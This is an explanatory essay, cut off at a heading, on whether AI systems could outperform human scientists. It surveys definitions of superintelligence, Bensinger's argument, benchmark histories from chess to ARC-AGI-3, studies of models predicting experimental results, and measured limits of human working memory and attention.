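# Could AI systems be superhuman at science? Human cognitive limits and the advantages of digital minds

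## What it would mean to be superhuman at science, and the argument that machines will be

Superhuman AI science is the idea that machines could do scientific research better than people. Programs already beat every human player at chess and Go, and working scientists use AI to predict the shapes of proteins, write code and prove theorems. Many philosophers and AI researchers expect research as a whole to go the same way. Their reasons concern brains and computers more than science itself. The brain is small and slow, and it evolved for other purposes, while people can copy software, speed it up and rewrite it. In its boldest version, the argument is that any one of these differences would put machines ahead, so the conclusion stands even if most of the reasons for it are wrong. The statistician I. J. Good published an early form of the idea in 1965. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the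 AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat it as a matter for practical planning. They think human-level AI may be a decade away or less, and they study what could come after it.

### The jobs that make up research

Research involves several different jobs. A scientist reads earlier findings, picks a question, forms a hypothesis, designs and runs an experiment, analyses the data, checks the result, and explains it to colleagues. Memory and speed help with reading, while picking a question depends on something closer to taste. Running an experiment takes hands or robots, though mathematicians don't need a laboratory at all. Experiments also often involve waiting while cells grow or a telescope gathers light. A machine could therefore be far better than any person at one of these jobs and very bad at another, so "superhuman at science" means little unless it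 is clear which jobs the machine does. A machine that excelled at analysing data but couldn't judge which questions matter would speed up a research group without being able to replace it.

Most of the AI systems in today's debate are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the amount of text or other input it can take into account at once. A model has billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that in training, an automated process feeds the model an input, checks the output, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct answer more likely, repeating this billions of times. Nobody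 programs the resulting skills by hand, and engineers know rather little about how a given set of weights produces them.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model or to run it afterwards. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as code and search. In mathematics, a formal proof spells out its reasoning so completely that a program such as Lean can check every step and hardly ever get it wrong. Checking is one of the jobs above, and biology has no comparable way to automate it.

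### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" also needs a human to compare with, and writers have at least four in mind.

The lowest standard is a typical person, which Genewein and colleagues use to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. For science this is a very low standard, since the median person has never published a finding or proved a new theorem. The first AGI's abilities would be uneven, though. Current models already beat people at many things, so by the time they reach the median in their weakest subjects, they will be far above it in their strongest.

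A higher bar is to outperform the best individual. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes at length from Good, who imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom also set this bar in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

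That exclusion is a problem when judging science, because science is mostly the work of groups. A machine could outperform every living physicist individually and still achieve less than physicists do together. The third comparison is therefore with a large team of experts, and Genewein and colleagues use it to define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a general system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They picture tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The ASI has to beat them reliably, in a tenth of the time or less. Even with 10,000 experts, the low end, it would have to improve on 100,000 years of expert labour within one year. A system that only matched a good expert in every field at once would fall between AGI and ASI on this scale, though no human has ever come close to doing that.

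The experts in this picture have only the technology and textbooks of 2010 because of the fourth comparison, which is with people who have tools. Tools make people more capable, so the human standard keeps rising. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at anything by building an ASI and asking it. Freezing the technology at 2010 rules this out. Genewein and colleagues also consider calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the results. They set this definition aside, partly because it puts the bar higher, perhaps much higher, if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities. The definition is still useful because an AI scientist working alone will usually compete with a human scientist working with AI.

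The same achievement can count as superhuman or not, depending on which comparison a writer picks. Genewein and colleagues say that expensive runs of current systems have produced, among other things, a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. This was a famous open problem, so AI did what a whole field had not managed on that one task, but that is still far from "virtually all tasks".

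Genewein and colleagues base these definitions on a theoretical measure from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can calculate the score for a real system, but the measure is useful because it treats intelligence as a matter of degree. AGI and ASI are then two regions on one scale, and the exact boundaries between them matter little.

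### Faster, more numerous, or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine could surpass people, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, compares these to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Quality superintelligence is the hardest to picture. The usual analogy is with other animals, which would not work out calculus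 no matter how long they had or how many of them there were.

Four cases show where the definitions hold up and where they start to creak.

A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic by any of the comparisons above, including the one with a large team. But it is not a scientist, because arithmetic is only a small part of one job on the list. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such machines "savants", meaning systems that greatly exceed human performance in one or a few domains.

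The same paper puts protein-folding predictors in this class. The best known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold is a more interesting savant than a calculator because predicting structures was itself a research field. But it does not decide which protein is worth studying, or notice that a surprising structure suggests a new drug. It is a narrow system, and Genewein and colleagues exclude it from ASI by name.

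If somebody could copy an average postdoc (a researcher a few years past the doctorate) into software and run the copy 1,000 times faster, it would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours. Bostrom would call this a speed superintelligence. Chalmers would not call it more intelligent, since he assumes that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a paper by Hutter, suggests that speed and intelligence are harder to separate. If an agent speeds up while its surroundings stay the same, it has longer to think before each decision, so its decisions usually get better, which from outside looks a lot like intelligence. The difference may hardly matter to a scientist with a deadline, but it matters a great deal when a problem needs an idea that no average postdoc would ever have. The fast postdoc would also fall far short of the demanding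 definition of ASI, because at 1,000 years of work per calendar year it would need a century to put in the rival team's 100,000 years.

A thousand such copies would put in those 100,000 years in about five weeks. They easily meet the standard if only hours count, but whether they really meet it depends on how far quantity can substitute for quality. The copies have to split the problem into parts and pass results to one another, which takes time. They also start with the same training and the same blind spots, and *Superintelligence 5* names variety of knowledge and approach as a reason why human groups sometimes outthink a single person. The copies would have to acquire that variety by studying different things. But Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so copies that failed to solve a hard problem directly might spend a few subjective centuries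 designing a better mind to solve it.

### Bensinger's premises

In April 2023, Rob Bensinger, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies and warns about the dangers of advanced AI, published *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. It begins with a short version of the argument that machines will become superhuman at science. Bensinger was mainly arguing that AI is likely to destroy humanity, but the claim about science is his first step and can be judged separately from the rest.

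Bensinger's argument starts from a threshold he calls "STEM-level AGI" (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). A companion essay, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, describes this as an AI with "the basic mental machinery" to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. The definition does not require knowledge of those sciences, so such a system might be bad at physics because it has not studied it. The threshold is higher than the median-person AGI of Genewein and colleagues, at least for science, and far below their ASI. Bensinger gives six premises for thinking that a system at this threshold would soon surpass human scientists.

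1. Machines have already passed people on narrow tasks, often suddenly. Within about a year, Go programs went from losing to the weakest human professionals to beating the strongest.
2. Human reasoning has visible limits and biases. People struggle to multiply two modest numbers in their heads, can keep very little in mind at once, and have sometimes taken decades over advances that were technically simple.
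3. Evolution never selected the brain for science. The nearest it came was favouring abilities such as telling four objects from five.
4. Engineers can optimise for science. They can shape a system for mathematics or engineering on purpose, with a great many tools that evolution lacked.
5. Software scales with compute. More hardware can make a program more capable, and developers spend far more compute on finding a good reasoner than on running it.
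6. Any one advantage would suffice. Speed alone would do it, or mathematical ability, or the capacity to grow with more hardware, or skill at optimising that hardware, even if the system had no other edge at first.

The first premise offers a precedent. The second and third are about people, and they support the thought that much better performance than ours is possible. The fourth and fifth describe how machines could achieve it. Each premise has its critics, but none is very contentious on its own. The first looks weakest as it stands, because a Go program considers only sequences of board positions, while a scientist has to decide which features of the world to think about and in how much detail. Bensinger himself calls the example unrepresentative, and he grants that reasoning about the physical universe poses a different kind of problem.

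The argument's strong conclusion rests on its sixth premise. Bensinger describes rapid superhuman science as "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several advantages would be enough to bring it about. The opposite prospect, in which machines reach the level of human scientists and stay near it long enough for society to adjust, is "conjunctive" because it requires a whole series of conditions to hold at once. The argument depends heavily on whether the advantages are separate enough for this reasoning to work, which is a hard question.

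All six premises assume a STEM-level AGI and concern what would happen after a machine matched human scientific reasoning, not how to build one. Bensinger thought in 2023 that people would build general reasoners before any narrow system could match a good human scientist across all the work of even a single field. Someone who doubts that current methods can produce a general reasoner may accept every premise and still expect nothing dramatic soon.

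### Possible, likely, or immediate and vast

People who say that AI will be superhuman at science may mean any of three things, and objections to one often don't apply to the others.

The weakest claim is that such a machine is possible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", because they depend on the brain, which has tight constraints on its number of cells, energy supply, memory and signal speed. Anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible has to hold either that the brain does something no machine could ever do, or that human intelligence is already the highest possible. Chalmers considers both objections and finds neither persuasive. The machine would not have to be conscious, since only its results matter here. Chalmers is willing to measure intelligence purely by behaviour,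 and Bostrom's 1998 definition also leaves open whether the machine is conscious.

The middle claim is that superhuman science is likely once machines have caught up with human scientists. This requires a practical way to improve AI beyond human level, as well as the possibility of greater intelligence. Chalmers makes it depend on whether the method that produces human-level AI is "extendible", meaning that it can easily be improved to produce something smarter. Biological reproduction, the standard way to make a human-level intelligence, is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce smarter babies. Copying a brain into software might not be extendible either, since past a certain point a more faithful copy is no smarter. Machine learning seems more promising, because developers can usually improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Genewein and colleagues also think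 AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI ...". In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger argues that the human range is a small target, so "falling exactly in the human capability range, and staying there, seems unlikely".

This middle claim can fail even if the first is true. Human intelligence might be a local peak, with better minds possible but no easy path to them. People might also decide to stop. Chalmers's conclusion holds only in the absence of what he calls defeaters (disasters, lack of interest, deliberate prevention).

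Bensinger makes the strongest claim, that machines will surpass human scientists almost at once and by an enormous margin. "Soon" means very different lengths of time in this literature. Chalmers cautiously takes it to mean "within decades" for the step from human-level AI to AI beyond the cleverest human, but says that "within years" would not be unreasonable. In his MIRI essay, Bensinger writes "immediately, or very soon after". The companion essay defines "early" STEM-level AGI as any built within five years of the technology's invention, which it dates from the moment a developer correctly sees that it could build such a system within a year.

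Far more objections apply here. Experiments may take just as long however quick the experimenter is. Each improvement may also be smaller than the last. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence lets the next generation gain only 5%, and the one after that 2.5%. Continued forever, this series levels off about 21% above where it began. If it began with the best human scientist, the result would be superhuman and well worth having, but not vastly superhuman. Genewein and colleagues also weigh growing compute against diminishing returns from research, and they do not think anyone can yet tell which will have the larger effect. They add that even an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

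The usual label for the other camp, "slow takeoff", can mislead on this point. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known defender of gradual progress. As Bensinger understands them, Christiano's scenarios also leave little time between a machine that equals human scientists and superintelligence. The disagreement in 2023 was mostly about progress up to human level, which Christiano expected to take decades from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model.

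### How the lists of advantages grew

Good's 1965 argument relied on one observation, that designing machines is an intellectual activity, rather than on a list of advantages. A machine better than people at all intellectual activities would therefore be better at designing machines, and its successors would be better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Chalmers restated this as explicit premises that philosophers could examine. Human-level AI will come (the equivalence premise), it will lead to AI beyond the most intelligent human (the extension premise), and that will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse (the amplification premise). He also saw that the argument works without a general quantity called intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps to create systems with more of that same ability,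 and the thing we care about increases with it. Whether skill at science would increase with skill at programming is then a factual question. Chalmers thought the link more plausible for science than for happiness, but he did not treat it as obvious.

The catalogues came next. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed the ways in which a digital mind, meaning any mind that runs on a computer, might outdo a human. Two years later Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offered ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, brought the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and gave a short list in one of its online supplements, *How smart could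 a superintelligence get?*

| List | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Sotala, 2012 | Hardware (serial speed, parallel power, memory); self-improvement (better algorithms, new mental modules, adjustable motivation); co-operation (copying, shared aims, transfer of skills); freedom from human handicaps such as bias |
| Bostrom, 2014, at AI Impacts | Speed of components, speed of internal communication, number of components, storage, reliability and lifespan; editability, copying, shared goals, shared memory, new modules and algorithms |
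| Bensinger, 2023 | Speed, mathematical ability, scaling with hardware, skill at optimising hardware (given as examples) |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* | Speed, no need for sleep or food, copying, trading of experiences, better quality of thought |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Input and output speed, processing speed, working memory and memorisation, freedom to move between computers, exact copying, sharing of experience |

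Speed and copying, or close equivalents, appear in most of the lists, and much of the rest depends on what each author wanted to show. Sotala has a separate category for human failings, including socially motivated thinking, where people believe what benefits them. Bostrom's ten points compare what brains and computers can do, but he calls it misleading to compare human working memory directly with a computer's memory chips, and he notes that minds can swap memories only if they store them in a common format. Genewein and colleagues keep only the advantages that grow as computers improve. They treat self-improvement separately, as one of four routes from AGI to ASI.

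Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to Bensinger's sixth premise. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* they argue that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. But they mean an advantage over humanity, and their example is the Spanish conquistadors. Another of the book's supplements, *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, compares the machines' advantage to an army having machine guns. An advantage big enough to win a war would not necessarily be enough to find a theory of quantum gravity, so the argument supports the claim about science less than it seems to.

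Some of the differences may also favour the brain. Genewein and colleagues mention that analog computation, which biology relies on, could in principle use less energy. They also discuss an argument from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who thinks the brain's limited capacity for communication is partly an advantage. Because people can take in and pass on so little information, they have to build compact models of the world and explain things through abstractions. A machine that can take in far more may never need to do this, and might not learn how. If Lawrence is right, the greater capacity usually counted as an advantage of digital minds would be somewhat of a handicap in science, which depends heavily on good abstractions. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, but they leave open whether that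 is enough.

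## What machines' wins on narrow tasks show about science

Bensinger's first premise was that machines often overtake people suddenly on narrow tasks. How much we can infer from this about science depends on how long machines actually took to overtake people, and on how similar playing chess or sorting photos is to research.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

The human range on a task runs from a beginner's performance to the best person's. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) is one of a series of case studies that date when machines entered and left this range. Chess has the best records because players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. The study puts the bottom of the range at 800, a typical beginner's rating, and the top at the highest rating of any human player. A diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist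 Hans Moravec puts a machine at about 800 in 1957, though Moravec gives no source. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't prove which player is stronger overall. The study therefore dates machines' exit from the range to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov, the top human, was rated 2851.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Time between |
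|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating of 800, 1957 | Higher rating than any human, 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | Probably beginner level, about 1956 | Six draws with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Win over the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Win over a new player, 1998 | Win over a strong professional, 2018 | About 21 years |
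| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert level, 1996 | Level with eye specialists, 2016 | 20 years |
| Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | Median of five volunteers, 2012 | Better than one trained annotator, 2015 | 3 years |

Go programs spent three decades at amateur level before they overtook the professionals, even though Go is the standard example of sudden progress. For the early years, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki, which suggest that programs were already better than beginners by 1987. The evidence for the top of the range is firmer. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017, and by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Bensinger's figure of a single year, which the MIRI essay takes from the careers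 organisation 80,000 Hours, covers only the progress from the weakest professionals to the strongest.

The evidence for the other games is thinner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers the bottom of the range partly from a 1956 television demonstration that impressed IBM's shareholders. At the top of the range, the program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of illness after six draws. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) concludes only that DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a high professional level. How well AlphaStar compares with people depends on whether it is allowed to issue commands faster than a human hand can.

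AI may have crossed the human range on photographs quickly as much because of which people were tested as because of how fast the machines improved. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five volunteers set the lower end, with a median accuracy of 81%, and a single annotator who had practised on the categories set the upper end, with an error rate of 5.1%. Hardly anybody seriously practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so nobody knows how well a champion could do, and a narrower range takes less time to cross. The study of eye disease covers only the last part of the range, because the first program, in 1996, was already close to the specialists. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says the remaining step took about ten years, although the dates given are twenty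 years apart. Even a small part of the human range can take a long time to cross. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that developers tested their programs on some other tasks only against experts, which leaves the lower end of the range unknown.

The record supports half of Bensinger's premise well, because machines kept improving after they reached the level of the best humans. By July 2020 the top chess program had a rating of 3558, while the human record was 2882. If the two rating lists are comparable, the standard Elo formula would give the best human about 2% of the points in a match. That comparison is uncertain because people and programs mostly play in separate pools. But machines mostly moved through the range of human ability slowly, and it can take them decades to get from beginner to champion level.

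### Faster crossings in 2026

Some recent progress has been much quicker. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to experiment to learn how each one works and then use that knowledge to finish it. This is a little like science, and certainly closer to it than chess is. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

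*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test's technical report, describes a harsh scoring rule. A system's score on each level it completes depends on the square of the ratio between a baseline number of actions, set at roughly the median person's, and the number the system takes. A system that finished every level in twice as many actions as the baseline would get 25%, and one that needed ten times as many would get 1%. A very low score could therefore come from inefficiency alone, but the models were also getting stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions a game in which, as late as July, no leading model on the official list had got past the first level.

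Scores then rose within months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), but 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

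One model can get two such different scores because of its harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this as the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it retains between requests. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize wants identical conditions for every model, which makes sense for ranking them. The adapted setup seems fairer for judging how a model might do as a scientist, since human scientists can remember their reasoning from one step to the next.

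The change since March is very large on either setup. About six months after the test came out, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. But the median is the middle of the human range, and the chess study counted that range as crossed only once a program had surpassed the best player in the world.

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 100% on the 2026 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026). AI now matches the best young competitors but can't outscore them on this test, because nobody can score more than full marks.

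### Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting how an experiment will turn out is much closer to research than solving contest problems or puzzle games, because scientists do it whenever they decide which experiments are worth running. It also allows a direct comparison between people and models, since both can predict the result of the same experiment.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test that pairs summaries of recent *Journal of Neuroscience* papers with versions altered to report a different but plausible result. Models and human experts had to pick the real summary from each pair. The researchers took a model's choice to be the version whose text was more predictable, based on the probabilities the model assigned to it. Models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscience experts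 averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The human average rose only to 66.2% when the researchers counted only answers from people who rated their own expertise on the item most highly.

Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had already seen the papers in BrainBench. They found none of the statistical signs of memorised text that were present for the Gettysburg Address. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early papers were more likely to have circulated before training ended. When the researchers showed the models only the sentences containing the result, scores dropped sharply, so the models must have been using the background and methods as well.

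A system built on a language model has also beaten human experts at predicting the results of AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers and tested whether people and models could tell which had worked better. Their system combined a search tool for papers with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 such pairs. In research on language processing, it scored 64.4%, while human experts scored 48.9%, which is about chance. The system also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have looked up.

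Results are less impressive when the test-taker has to produce a prediction instead of choosing between two. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some were multiple choice, but most required a number or an explanation in the test-taker's own words. Both models and experts did poorly. The fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts working in their own subfields scored about 20%, slightly below the best models.

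The experts judged their own accuracy much better than the models did. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered very feasible. The models' ratings had almost no relation to their accuracy. A laboratory could therefore choose to act only on the experts' confident predictions, but it couldn't use the models' ratings to pick out their good guesses. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when they were more confident. The difference may be partly due to how confidence was measured, since Luo and colleagues calculated it from the models' probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate themselves from one to five.

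In the social sciences, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* covers 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. GPT-4, a model from 2023, predicted the effects about as accurately as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that the effects it predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its forecasts with the human ones was more accurate than using either alone. In *Edustories* (2026), experts predicted how teachers' classroom interventions would turn out with 57% to 64% accuracy, ahead of language models at 46% to 58%.

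Most of these comparisons involve models that are now old. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models by asking how much a proposed change to a machine-learning program would alter its score, then checking the answers against real runs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes, and it underestimated the large changes. The researchers estimate that choosing the idea it rated highest from a long list would capture about 70% of the gain from the best idea. That is useful when each run is expensive, but the study had no human forecasters for comparison. Models have therefore clearly beaten experts only at choosing between two options, and the best models of late 2025 were only roughly level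 with people on open-ended prediction.

### From narrow tasks to research

In a MIRI essay, Bensinger argues that humans are not near a cognitive ceiling and that narrow AI often far surpasses them, so "it would be weird if scientific reasoning were an exception." AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, compares intelligence to size and strength, where people long ago built things that far exceed their own bodies. A chess rating of 2851 matters to people because it was Kasparov's, but nothing in the rules of chess changes at that level, so there is no reason to expect an improving program to stop there.

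AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) mentions exceptions such as tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly, and choosing lunch from a menu, where a better choice wouldn't be worth much more. Science seems unlike both. If experts get 20% of predictions right, there is plenty of room to do better, even if nobody could have foreseen some of the results.

Language models might be a different sort of exception, because they learn from human writing and so may level off at the ability of the people who wrote it. BrainBench is evidence against this, at least for one skill, because the models learned from the scientific literature and then outscored the kind of people who write it. A paper records what happened in an experiment as well as what its authors thought, so a program that becomes very good at predicting papers must also learn something about experiments.

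The best reason to doubt that these wins carry over to science is that the tasks involved are unusually easy to practise. Every game of Go ends in a clear result, and the October 2017 version of AlphaGo learned entirely by playing against itself. Nobody can run a million drug trials overnight, and no scoring rule measures whether a research question was worth asking. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, calls the ARC-AGI-3 result impressive but expects the model to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world work.

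Parts of science do have these features, though. Lean can check a proof, and a machine-learning experiment ends with a score. BrainBench also shows that models can learn some scientific judgement from reading, without practice at running experiments. The objection is a good reason to expect AI to surpass humans in mathematics and computing first, but a weaker reason to think it will never do so in biology.

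Machines have won on some tasks that doubters had named in advance, which weakens the objection that people remember the tasks machines won and forget the rest. That objection applies better to chess, which became a milestone in AI partly because machines got good at it. In a 2021 passage that Bensinger quotes in the MIRI essay, Nate Soares recalls that people used to cite image recognition, Go, StarCraft and simple programming as evidence that general AI was far off, and machines have since learned to do them all. ARC-AGI-3 was likewise a public test that models failed before they passed it.

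Some selection bias remains. A history of completed crossings of the human range leaves out the tasks on which machines are still within that range, so it makes crossings look faster than they are. The record of wins and losses also omits the parts of research that nobody knows how to score.

A machine can also pass a test without having the skill that the test is supposed to measure. Years after programs had beaten the trained annotator on ImageNet, AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people were still better at recognising objects in real-world use. On BrainBench, quite small models did about as well as much larger ones, and models and experts mostly found different items hard. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reported that models trained on reversed text also excelled at the test. A neuroscientist could not learn the field from reversed text, so the way the models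 answer the questions isn't much like expert reasoning.

Bickley is right that a system can forecast behaviour without understanding what causes it. This hardly matters to researchers who only want to know which of two experiments will work, but it matters a lot to those who want to know why. Games don't have this problem, since a program that reliably beats the world champion at chess is good at chess by any sensible definition. Most tests of scientific ability stand in for a larger skill, so a high score is weaker evidence of that skill.

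Machine abilities are uneven, and science might depend on the ones that lag. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that AI already combines roughly human reasoning with superhuman speed and memory, but may never have much better judgement or taste than people. Its example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who sounds superhuman when discussing mathematics but like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch. People may have specialised so heavily in drawing conclusions from sparse evidence that they are already almost as good at it as anything can be. If so, machines would transform the calculating and reading in research but only match good scientists at deciding what to work on.

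Choosing between two research ideas calls for scientific judgement, but the experts Wen and colleagues recruited for this task did no better than chance. A modified GPT-4.1 did better on the same task, which shows that the experts had not reached a theoretical limit.

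## The limits of human thinking that matter for science

Bensinger's second premise was that human reasoning has obvious limits. Psychologists have measured several of them, and the capacities they found are often startlingly small. But a limit leaves room for a machine to do better science only if it slows research down and people haven't already got around it with pencils, computers and colleagues.

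### Working memory

Working memory is the small amount of information a mind can hold and work on at once. The standard test is to read out a list of digits and ask the listener to repeat it. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller noted that most adults manage about seven. The span hardly depends on how much information each item carries. People can repeat about nine binary digits or five short words, although a word carries far more information. Miller concluded that memory holds a roughly fixed number of familiar units, which he called "chunks".

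Seven items is probably too high an estimate of short-term memory's capacity, because people repeat digits under their breath and group them as they listen. In 2001, Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that prevent both and arrived at about four chunks. In one of them, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel flashed a few coloured squares for a tenth of a second and showed them again about a second later, sometimes with one colour changed. People almost never missed the change among three squares, and they got steadily worse from four upwards. Psychologists still argue about whether memory has a fixed number of slots or one resource that people spread more thinly over more items, but the total is small in either case.

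People can hold more in working memory by chunking, which means grouping items into familiar units. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. On the first attempt, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner placed about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage almost vanished. In another study, a student trained for over 200 hours and raised his digit span from seven to 79, mostly by treating groups of digits as running times, but his span for letters stayed at about six. Chunking therefore helps only with material that a person has practised, and at the frontier of a science much of the material is new to everyone.

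This limit makes it hard for scientists to work out how several causes interact, and a cell has thousands of interacting variables. In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues tested academics and graduate students on bar charts in which the effect of one variable depended on the values of others. Accuracy fell significantly when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and with five the participants did no better than guessing.

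### One thing at a time

Suppose a volunteer has to press a key when a light flashes and say a word when a tone sounds. If the tone follows the light within about a tenth of a second, the spoken response comes late, as though the second decision had to wait for the first. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) take this as evidence that the central part of thinking is strictly serial, while the eyes and ears process thousands of things in parallel. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, even though examining them all at once would be an enormous advantage.

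A shortage of neurons doesn't obviously explain why people can't run thoughts in parallel. A realistic circuit model of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough for 5,000 fruit fly brains. Meister told Scientific American that this inability is "a deep mystery". The bottleneck may also be less rigid than it seems. Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2001 that after several practice sessions, some people could do two simple tasks together with almost no delay. But these were tasks like pressing a key and naming a tone, which are much simpler than following two lines of proof at once.

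Concentrating on one thing also makes people miss other things, and this happens even to experts at work. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for the small nodules that can indicate cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 radiologists didn't report seeing it. This matters for science because a lot of research starts with an odd detail that nobody was looking for.

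### Ten bits per second

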